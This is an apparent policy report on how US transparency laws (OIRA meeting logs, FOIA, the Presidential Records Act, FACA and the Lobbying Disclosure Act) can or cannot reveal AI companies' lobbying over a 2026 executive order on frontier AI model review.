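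Compliance has been poor in the past. *New Report* summarises a 2011 study by the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation. The study found that OIRA never released all the documents and that agencies, with the partial exception of EPA, did not identify the changes. ProPublica reported that OIRA routinely declined to release the changes it had proposed or to name the White House advisers it had consulted. An outsider who is refused a document under the order can complain but cannot sue to enforce it, because Clinton ruled out such lawsuits.

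| | Agency rule under OIRA review | Draft executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hear a company's views | OIRA's administrator or a deputy, with the agency invited | Anyone involved |
| Record of a meeting | Subject, date and participants, posted online | None required |
| Company's written arguments | Posted online and put in the docket | No duty to publish, and no docket |
| Earlier draft | Available on request after publication | No duty to release |
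| Changes made during review | Agency must identify them after publication | No duty to identify them |

### What has changed since 2025

Most of these duties are still in force. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked a 2023 order in which President Biden had amended the review system, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The revocation removed the basis for OIRA's guidance on how to request meetings and what to disclose about them, but left Clinton's disclosure provisions in place. OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* still commits the office to disclosing all substantive communications with outsiders about rules under review.

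In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended OIRA review to independent regulatory agencies, such as the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Presidents had previously exempted these agencies' rules. The new order changes only the definition of "agency" in Clinton's order (Federal Register, 2025), so the disclosure duties now apply to reviews of these agencies' rules too. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions remain exempt. Clark told the newly covered agencies to submit guidance documents as well as rules, so OIRA's log covers more than ACUS's advice on private contacts does.

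The extension gives companies another, sometimes less transparent, place to lobby. A satellite company that presents its case to the FCC must normally file a summary of its arguments. If it makes the same case at OIRA, OIRA need only log the subject, date and participants' names, unless the company hands over a document.

In October 2025 OIRA also set shorter deadlines for reviewing rules that reduce regulation, as described in Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*. Opponents of such a rule now have less time to request a meeting, and they may first hear of the rule from OIRA's log, while a company that asked for it may already know it is coming.

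### What researchers found in the meeting log

The log has let researchers study lobbying at OIRA in ways that are not possible for executive orders. The Center for Progressive Reform examined 1,080 meetings held between October 2001 and June 2011, with 5,759 appearances by outsiders. Industry representatives made 65% of the appearances and public interest groups 12%. In 73% of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA met only with industry. About 43% of the meetings took place before the agency had released its proposal to the public. Rules discussed at meetings were 29% more likely to change than other rules.

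Stuart Shapiro, who used to review rules at OIRA, replied in The Regulatory Review's *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context* (2011). He pointed out that OIRA meets anyone who asks, and that a former administrator had begged public interest groups to request meetings, with little response. He doubted that a lack of money kept them away, since groups that can afford to file comments or go to court can afford a meeting. Shapiro also thought that stricter and more expensive rules would naturally attract both more lobbying and more changes. That is a good reason not to treat the 29% figure as the effect of lobbying, but it isn't evidence against the imbalance in who attended.

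The study also relied on OIRA's own label for whether a rule had changed, and even a corrected comma can count as a change. By Ballotpedia's count, OIRA recorded changes in 45 of the 52 reviews it completed in January 2026. Because the label applies to so many rules, it doesn't help much in judging who influenced which ones.

Haeder and Yackee used a better measure. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the drafts agencies submitted to OIRA with the rules they published. Of the 1,526 final rules in the study, which covered January 2005 to June 2011, outsiders had lobbied OIRA on only 126. The software comparison covered 119 of those, and the median rule changed by 11%. Each additional interest group that lobbied was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with another 2.3 points.

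Each meeting attended only by public interest groups was associated with about 5 points of change, more than twice the figure for industry. The estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, so the researchers did not count it as evidence of influence. But their data don't show that OIRA ignored these groups either.

Haeder and Yackee controlled for a rule's length, its economic importance and how often OIRA had reviewed it, but their results don't prove that lobbying caused the changes. They measured text changes only in rules that had drawn some lobbying, so their main comparison is between heavily and lightly lobbied rules. They also did not record whether the changes made rules weaker or stricter. On the other hand, they looked only at the last stage of review and would have missed any changes that lobbyists won earlier.

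### What a log of names and dates leaves out

One of Haeder and Yackee's examples shows how little a log entry can reveal. The Social Security Administration wanted more control over the judges who decide benefit claims, including a minimum number of cases per year. The judges' union met OMB officials and left no documents. The final rule dropped the minimum and turned a compulsory scheduling scheme into a three-year pilot. The researchers had to work out what the union probably wanted from comments its members had filed earlier with the agency, and an executive order would have no such comments.

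In another example, drug companies lobbied over a rule withdrawing an exemption for certain inhalers, and one group left a document asking for a later effective date for an asthma drug. The published rule allowed an extra year. An outsider could at least match the request to the change, though officials might have had their own reasons for the delay.

A meeting may also have no effect. A speaker in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA and the Public* recalled a series of meetings on a very controversial rule at which industry representatives said little more than that it was "really bad". The speaker thought these meetings achieved nothing because they had no content. They would look the same in the log as a meeting at which an engineer changed an official's mind.

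Some contacts never enter the log. The logging duty covers rules "under review", and OIRA often discusses a rule with an agency before the formal review begins. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported the Center for Progressive Reform's complaint that changes made during this "informal review" are not disclosed. Clark encouraged agencies to talk to OIRA before they submit a rule, because this speeds up the review. That is sensible, but it also moves some of the bargaining to a period when OIRA need not log a company's visit. A company can also lobby another White House office, such as the National Economic Council, whose ordinary meetings are not in OIRA's log.

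### Confidentiality, speed and the case for publishing a draft

Presidents have good reasons to draft some orders in private. Advisers may be less willing to admit doubts or suggest unpopular options if they expect their words to become public. Publishing a draft order that freezes a foreign company's assets would give the company time to move its money. An order responding to a cyberattack may have to take effect within hours. Trump also argued in Executive Order 14215 that elections already make presidents accountable to the public. The judges in *Sierra Club* were reluctant to expose President Carter's meeting with EPA partly for the same reason.

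Recording every outside contact would also take a lot of work. *The President Will See Whom Now*, an academic article on how presidents deal with organised interests, describes such contact as commonplace and quotes Barack Obama's recollection of "an endless flow of meetings with various constituency groups". A list that included every reception and courtesy visit could make the few conversations that mattered hard to find.

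Most of these arguments are for protecting what officials tell one another, but a company's request to change a clause is not internal advice. OIRA already treats the two differently, keeping draft rules and internal exchanges confidential during a review while posting a list of the outsiders who came to discuss the drafts. There is little sign that the list deters visitors. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* counted an average of 1.8 lobbying meetings a week at OIRA in 2003 and 4.8 in 2011, though these figures can't show how frank the visitors were or how many people made an unlogged phone call to someone else instead.

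Publishing a draft would let people respond to a proposed clause even if they didn't know who had asked for it, which a log cannot do. It would also remove the need to decide who counts as an outsider. Clinton's rules apply to people not employed by the executive branch, which might or might not include a part-time presidential adviser with investments in the industry.

The White House has published drafts of its own policies before. In April 2023 OIRA released draft guidance on its meetings with outsiders, held a public listening session and received 38 written submissions. *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023) explains how OIRA responded to them. The final version took more than eight months, which would be far too slow for many executive orders. But a president could set a comment period of a week and make exceptions for emergencies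 and classified material. A short period would favour companies with lawyers ready to respond, and a published draft would probably attract more lobbying, but everyone would at least be lobbying over the same text.

The argument for secrecy is weakest once officials start sharing a draft's contents with selected companies, as they did with the 2026 order. Publishing that draft the next morning would have given smaller competitors and the public a great deal of information that the briefed companies mostly had already.

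## Can open-records and advisory-committee laws expose the contacts later?

Nobody had to publish what companies asked for while the White House drafted the 2026 order, but three older statutes can reveal some private contacts later. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 preserves the papers of presidents and their closest aides and opens them years later. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) makes many outside advisory groups meet in public. These laws apply whether or not an agency is making a rule, so they can also cover executive orders and voluntary agreements.

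### Which White House offices must answer requests

In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or any unit whose "sole function" is to advise and assist the president. The Court read the law this way even though its definition of an agency mentions the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB. One request in that case sought notes of telephone calls Henry Kissinger had made as national security adviser. He had later moved the notes to the State Department, which is an agency, but the justices still treated them as White House papers. A FOIA request for White House notes of the May 2026 calls to Trump would fail for the same reason.

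An office within the Executive Office of the President counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) if it has powers of its own. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates federal cyber policy, therefore have to answer FOIA requests. ONCD does not process requests for the separate White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page.

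| Office | Part in the events of 2026 | Subject to FOIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Determines which models are covered | Yes, but a 1959 statute lets it withhold information about its activities |
| ONCD | Circulated the draft framework to companies | Yes |
| OSTP | Its director helped draft the order | Yes |
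| National Economic Council | Staff reportedly receptive to industry critics of the order | No |
| White House Office | Took part in the last discussions before the signing | No |
| Vice president's office | Staff reportedly receptive to industry critics | No |

FOIA does not cover the offices that were reportedly most receptive to industry critics. A company that emails its objections to ONCD creates a record that a rival can request, but it can avoid this by taking them to the National Economic Council instead.

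Some officials hold one job that open-records law covers and another that it doesn't. Kratsios directs OSTP and also advises the president personally, so whether the law covers a message about the order may depend on the capacity in which he received it. Using a private account would not settle the question, because the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that OSTP could not refuse to search for its then director's work emails merely because they were on an outside organisation's server.

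New government bodies can resist records requests by arguing that they are not agencies. The U.S. DOGE Service, the cost-cutting unit that Trump created in 2025, did so in a lawsuit by the watchdog group American Oversight. It said in a *Joint Status Report* that it would preserve the requested records but not release them, because it did not consider itself an agency. The Super Intelligence Force, which follows up on the accord, could make the same argument if its only job is to advise the president. Copies of its papers held by its chair, the director of national intelligence, might still be open to requests, because the director's office is an agency.

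### What the Presidential Records Act preserves

When FOIA does not cover papers because they come from the president's own staff, the Presidential Records Act generally does. The government owns these records, and they go to the National Archives when the president leaves office. They include what the president and close aides write or receive in their official work, even text messages on private phones, which staff must copy to an official account within 20 days. The act requires the president to ensure that decisions and deliberations are adequately documented, but it does not specifically require a note of every call. If nobody wrote down what David Sacks told Trump in May, the Archives will have no record of it.

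The public can request presidential records five years after an administration ends. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so requests can begin in January 2034. A president can close six categories of records for up to 12 years, in this case until January 2041. These include confidential business information and confidential advice between the president and advisers. Mark Zuckerberg sits on the president's science council, so archivists might class a note of his call as advice, even if he was speaking for Meta.

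Outsiders can do little in the meantime. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit largely barred private lawsuits over how a president keeps records. Congress and the courts can sometimes get documents sooner, but a competitor of the company that called cannot.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The fullest test of FOIA so far concerns the framework for frontier model review. A White House official told Axios on August 3 that the framework was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested a copy from ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It also asked for records showing which companies were involved and what legal authority the government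 relied on. In the same request, it sought the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had launched in July under another part of the order.

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request and 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite an urgent one. The group's counsel described the agencies' responses in the sworn *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. Commerce and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by September 1.

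The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 FOIA requests for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, in which it received 13 and processed 110. It had proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), only in March. Other agencies are slow too. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has worked on journalists' requests for more than a decade, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the government received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025. Simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

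Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) called the government's measures a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and said the group was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching for records by September 15 and to release them or justify withholding them by September 30. It argued that the case was urgent because officials apply the framework to each new model, and developers release new models every few weeks or months. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to renew the liability protections that companies sharing information with GOLD EAGLE relied on.

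OSTP released 132 pages within about two weeks. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything of interest was redacted. He learned little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the conversation.

The two sides filed a joint status report on September 15, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records that disclose GOLD EAGLE's terms and were given to companies, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that ONCD answered on October 30 for all four defendants. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump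 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the agencies refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which an agency describes each document it is withholding and gives its reasons.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
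| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even this refusal gave the public some facts. The framework's date supports the White House's statement that agencies met their August 1 deadline. The messages to companies begin on June 25, so officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the procedure for doing so. The index lists no document described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

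The draft order may be the most useful document on the list for studying industry influence. It dates from May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing and nine days before he signed the revised text. It would show whether officials had already cut the review window from 90 days to 30, but it might not show who asked for the cut. The government cites the draft for a different reason, as its record of the legal authority for the two programmes.

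### Are the grounds for secrecy convincing?

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. ONCD wrote that releasing the records could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". But when the White House official told Axios on August 3 why the administration was not releasing details, the official said that just because things are "unclassified" doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The 2026 order did not classify the framework either.

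The two positions are hard but not impossible to reconcile. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the seven pages may include some classified details about testing. Officials may also have classified the text after August 3. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official oversees the decision and the government has not officially released the information. Judges usually defer to agencies on classification and seldom treat an anonymous remark to a reporter as an official release.

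The weaker part of the claim is that none of the framework can be separated and released. FOIA requires agencies to disclose any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Under the order, the framework was to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. It isn't obvious why every sentence on those matters would endanger national security if released, especially when officials had gone over the framework with a group of companies.

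Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. That protection fits a company's report of a software flaw better than it fits a procedure that officials wrote themselves.

The claim under exemption 4, for confidential business information, is stronger. According to the index, the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to ONCD, and few businesses publish them. But the messages also record which customers the government approved, an official decision about who gets early access to a powerful model. A court could order ONCD to release the dates and senders but let it black out the names.

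Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. These privileges fit the May 24 draft, which officials wrote before Trump decided and which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The finished framework is harder to withhold, because the deliberative privilege does not normally cover a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying. The presidential privilege can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington, objecting to governing by "secret law", refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government.

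Officials have also shown the framework to outsiders, which undermines any claim that it is an internal document. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that exemption 5 did not protect papers that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department about water rights, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. AI companies commenting on a draft that will govern their products are in a similar position. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's claims.

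Even if Protect Democracy wins its case outright, it may learn little about lobbying, because it asked for the rules and the names of those involved, not the companies' arguments. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, ONCD sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three jointly submitted edits. Those edits would show what the companies wanted changed. Anyone can request them because they went to an agency, and after the tribes' case the government would struggle to argue that they are internal. It would probably cite the exemptions for business secrets and national security instead.

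### When outside advisers must meet in public

FACA is the only one of the three statutes that could regularly reveal an argument in time for someone to answer it. It applies when the president or an agency establishes or uses a group to obtain advice, and at least one member is not a federal official. Such a group needs a charter and a membership fairly balanced in its points of view. It must announce its meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, let people submit statements and keep detailed minutes. The public can also see its working papers, subject to FOIA's exemptions. If such a committee had advised on the 2026 order, a small developer could have watched the debate and replied before the president signed.

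The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is also fairly easy to avoid. The leading case, *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), concerned the health care reform task force that President Clinton asked Hillary Clinton to chair. The other members were all government officials. The D.C. Circuit counted the First Lady as an official too for FACA's purposes, which made the task force exempt.

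The task force also had a working group of several hundred people, including temporary staff and consultants, and the judges sent that part of the case back for more fact-finding. They reasoned that Congress was worried about advice from a group, which carries more political weight than individuals' separate views. A group normally falls under the act only if it has "an organized structure, a fixed membership, and a specific purpose". A consultant who takes part as the members do can count as a member, but one who attends only occasionally does not. The government made the working group's papers public in 1994, the year the reform failed in Congress.

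Litigation over the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney led in 2001 narrowed the act further. The task force's official members all worked for the government, but Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so regularly that they had become members in practice. In 2004 the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to give more weight to the burden that document demands place on a president and vice president. A year later the D.C. Circuit held that a committee of officials is exempt unless the president gives an outsider a vote or, if the committee decides by consensus, a veto. The court compared an influential outsider to a congressional aide, who may shape a committee's decisions without being a member.

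There is good reason for such a clear rule, because if any influential visitor could turn a meeting of officials into a public committee, officials might stop inviting visitors, and judges would have to question White House staff to find out who had been persuasive. But the rule makes FACA depend on formal power, and a company usually wants its wording adopted, which doesn't require a vote.

Government-wide regulations also exempt meetings where officials ask people for their individual views and bodies whose work is mainly operational. GOLD EAGLE probably qualifies as operational because its participants find and fix software flaws. If they began recommending policy on how quickly companies should disclose those flaws, the exemption would be harder to defend.

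Enforcement is uncertain even when the act applies. In 1994, a federal appeals court barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a panel's report on a rare sturgeon because the panel had broken the act's rules, but judges rarely block the use of a report. In 2025, environmental groups sued over a climate report that five scientists had privately written for the Energy Department, and the department dissolved the scientists' group within weeks. By then, the EPA had cited the report in a proposed rule.

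### Which AI bodies does the act cover?

The clearest case is the president's science council, which Trump re-established by executive order in January 2025 with up to 24 members, most of them from outside the government. FACA covers the council, so the full council would normally have to discuss in public any recommendation to change frontier model review, though small groups of members can prepare drafts in private first. The act does not apply when Sacks, one of the co-chairs, calls the president to give his own opinion.

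The ten-person board is harder to assess because it may not exist. On September 29, Trump said he was considering one to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who would serve on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether the Force replaced the board or the board is still to come.

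If Trump creates the board, whether FACA covers it will depend on who sits on it and what they do. FACA would apply if company executives were members and advised the president. A board with power to approve or reject safety tests could claim to be operational, and therefore exempt from FACA's openness rules. Trump could also have the director of national intelligence set up the board, because FACA lets the director exempt advisory committees established by that office for national security reasons.

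The Super Intelligence Force has no outside members among those named so far, which puts it in the same position as Cheney's task force. Four officials lead it (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Claire Carter, Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), and it can hear from all of them in private as long as none of them gets a vote.

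The company briefings on the framework probably fall outside FACA as well. At the August 4 meeting, White House staff mainly explained a document, and companies were there to listen and ask questions. The joint edits to the earlier draft look more like group advice, since three competitors agreed on a single set of changes. But in 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department could consult an American Bar Association committee on judicial nominees without bringing it under FACA, because the government had not created the committee. If the three companies chose on their own to respond jointly, the same reasoning would keep FACA from applying to them. If ONCD asked them to form a group and agree on a text, a challenger would have a better case, though three companies and one set of edits may still lack the fixed structure that the judges in the health care case looked for.

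### Does the prospect of later disclosure deter anyone?

FOIA can expose industry's influence on the wording of an executive order. Cheney's task force did not have to open its meetings, but the Energy Department had to answer FOIA requests, and in March 2002 a court order forced it to release thousands of pages to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They included a March 2001 email in which the American Petroleum Institute sent a department official draft text for an executive order on energy. President Bush signed an order in May 2001. The council found that it closely followed the institute's draft and that one key passage was nearly identical.

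The disclosure came ten months after the signing and embarrassed the administration, but Bush did not withdraw the order, and agencies were still applying it two decades later. The names of the roughly 300 groups and people who had met the task force did not emerge until 2007, when a former White House official leaked a list to The Washington Post. Congress had passed a major energy law two years earlier.

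A company deciding whether to make a private request in 2026 could reasonably conclude that it had little to fear from later disclosure. Exposure might damage its reputation, but probably after it had got what it wanted. An executive who telephones the president can expect any records to stay closed until at least 2034. Writing to an agency is riskier, but a cautious company can telephone instead. FOIA may therefore change how companies communicate more than what they ask for. Nobody can count the requests that companies decided not to make, so the size of the deterrent is a matter of judgement, but it is probably small for contacts with the White House.

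Late disclosure is more useful when officials keep making decisions under the same rules. If a court released the framework and the trusted-partner messages in 2027, a rejected customer could still learn how officials had chosen others and use that knowledge in its next application. The change from 90 days to 30, by contrast, was a single decision, so learning who asked for it would help critics only if the president were willing to amend the order.

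## What do lobbying registers reveal, and what do they miss?

Companies that employ lobbyists must file public reports every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, whereas records requests can take months or years. The act also covers contacts with the president and White House staff, whom FOIA leaves out. The reports show which AI companies lobbied the White House, roughly how much they spent and which lobbyists they employed. The companies do not have to disclose the date of any conversation or what they asked for, and they may not have to report a call from their chief executive.

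### Who counts as a lobbyist

Whether a company must register depends on several linked definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, as published by the Government Publishing Office. In the executive branch, "covered officials" are the president, the vice president, anyone working in the Executive Office of the President, generals and admirals, senior officials such as cabinet secretaries, and certain lower-ranking political appointees. Members of Congress and their staff are also covered. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not, according to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An AI company could therefore spend a week discussing test methods with career scientists at NIST without making a lobbying contact.

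A "lobbying contact" is a spoken or written communication to a covered official on behalf of a client. It must concern one of several subjects, such as writing, changing or adopting a federal "rule, regulation, Executive order, or any other program, policy, or position". Asking the president to shorten the review window in the 2026 order would qualify. The subjects also include how officials carry out a programme, so the definition should cover a developer who urges a White House aide to clear a favoured customer as a trusted partner.

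Congress made 19 exceptions to the definition of a lobbying contact. Some cover communications that are already public, such as testimony to a congressional committee or comments in a docket. Others could keep much of the discussion about frontier model review out of the register. A company makes no lobbying contact when it answers in writing an official's request for specific information, when it takes part in an advisory committee under FACA, or when reporting the communication would reveal something the law forbids it to disclose. That last exception might apply to talks about the classified benchmark. If White House officials asked three developers for specific information about a draft of the framework, the developers could argue that their written reply was exempt, though proposed edits look more like advocacy than information.

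A "lobbyist" is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Preparation and research for contacts count towards the 20%. A company with at least one such employee must register within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client.

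| Test | What the LDA requires | One call from a chief executive to the president |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A covered official | Passes |
| Subject | A listed subject, such as an executive order | Passes, if they discuss what the order should contain |
| Client | Someone who pays the caller | Passes, because a company can be its own client |
| Number of contacts | More than one | Fails |
| Time | At least 20% of working time over three months | Fails in almost every case |

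### Why the call can go unreported

Twenty per cent of a quarter is about 13 working days. A chief executive could telephone the president every week and stay far below that. In an example from the official guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The contractor must include the cost of the trip and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying expenses, but it does not report the executive's name, because the executive is not a lobbyist.

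A telephone call costs even less than a flight, and companies round their expenses to the nearest $10,000. If Mark Zuckerberg discussed the text of the 2026 order with Trump in May, Meta would have had to count his time, but nobody could have identified it in the total. The call also would not have put the White House on Meta's list of bodies contacted, because that list covers only contacts by lobbyists. The same rules apply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The public learned that he would meet administration officials and members of both parties because OpenAI chose to confirm it through a spokesperson after the signing, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government.

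The act applies less clearly to David Sacks's conversations. If he spoke for his venture capital firm, the firm might count as his client. If he spoke only for himself, he may have had no client. If he spoke as co-chair of the president's science council, he could try to claim the exception for advisory committees.

Companies can also divide the work so that nobody meets the definition of a lobbyist. In another example from the guidance, one lawyer makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while her colleague spends 25% of his time on it but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays. There is a reasonable case for such a threshold, because without one a small business owner who wrote twice to a senator might have to register, and the reports would fill up with people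 who barely lobby. But the test measures time spent lobbying, and a chief executive's influence depends very little on that.

Even a full report would have come too late for the 2026 order. Companies have 20 days after the end of each quarter to file lobbying reports, so those covering the May discussions were not due until July 20, which was 48 days after Trump signed the order.

### One quarterly report, line by line

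Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the company signed on July 20, is an example of a fairly detailed filing. It covers April to June, when officials were negotiating the 2026 order and Trump signed it. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, puts Anthropic's lobbying spending for that quarter at $1.97 million.

| Line | What Anthropic reported | What the LDA let it leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 13: expenses | $1.97 million | How much it spent on each issue or agency |
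| 15: general issue areas | Seven, including computing, defence, energy and labour | How much time it spent on each |
| 16: specific issues | Bills by number, and topics such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" | Its position, and any wording it wanted |
| 17: bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce and Treasury | Officials' names, and the dates and number of contacts |
| 18: lobbyists | Seven employees | Executives and engineers who are not lobbyists, and outside firms' staff |

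Anthropic did not mention an executive order in the report, although the LDA expressly covers them. It may have considered the 2026 order part of "oversight", or of "legislation, regulations and standards", which it also listed. It gave a docket number for an export control rule, BIS-2025-0001, which readers can use to find public comments on the rule, but the 2026 order had no docket to cite.

Comparing this with Anthropic's first-quarter report (2026) is more informative. The company listed the White House as the only part of the executive branch its lobbyists contacted from January to March. Commerce and the Treasury first appear in the second-quarter report, as do "oversight" and "cybersecurity" among the issues. These changes are consistent with lobbying on the order, since Commerce wanted to run the tests and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured signing it. But Commerce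 also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, which would have given the company an urgent reason to contact the department. The reports don't link issues to particular agencies or dates, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

The earlier report also lists the former government jobs of three lobbyists who were new to Anthropic. Benjamin Merkel, for example, had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The second-quarter report omits these jobs because a company has to list them only once for each client. Someone who read only the later report would not learn that a recent White House official was lobbying for the company.

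Other companies' reports are vaguer. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, lists the company's specific issues in the computing area as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under the guidance, an entry must be enough on its own to tell the public what the specific issues were, and this one does not appear to be. But the guidance does not have the force of law, and the officials who wrote it cannot enforce the act.

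### How much AI companies spend

Anthropic's spending on lobbying has grown quickly. LegiList, a website that compiles the filings, shows the company spending $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and about $3.1 million in all of 2025. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent about $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, just behind the chipmaker Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

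The older technology companies still spend more. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put Meta at $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon at $4.4 million, Google at $3.6 million and Microsoft at $2 million. A year later Meta was still first, with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These companies also lobby on other issues, such as taxes, trade and children's online safety, and they don't report their spending on AI lobbying separately.

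Trackers of lobbying spending sometimes disagree. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. This implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but CNBC's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count them twice because companies are supposed to include those fees in their own totals. Either series can show a trend, as long as it isn't mixed with the other.

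Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Anthropic uses the LDA's own definitions. A company that uses the tax code's definitions counts contacts with fewer executive branch officials, but also counts lobbying of state governments and campaigns to get the public to contact politicians. Two companies that did the same work could therefore report different amounts.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, counted 324 for the same six companies in the second quarter.

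Estimates for AI lobbying as a whole are much larger and less exact. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The consumer group searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers", so a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once would count as much as someone who worked on model testing all year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

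None of these totals includes money for elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups affiliated with the industry ahead of the 2026 midterms. That is far more than the companies spent on lobbying, but the money goes towards choosing who holds office rather than discussing the wording of a requirement. Some of the groups that spend it don't disclose their donors.

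### Who stays off the register?

Most lobbyists who file reports seem to do so honestly. Every year GAO, Congress's audit agency, asks a sample of lobbyists for evidence of what they reported. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of all such reports. However, about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' former government jobs.

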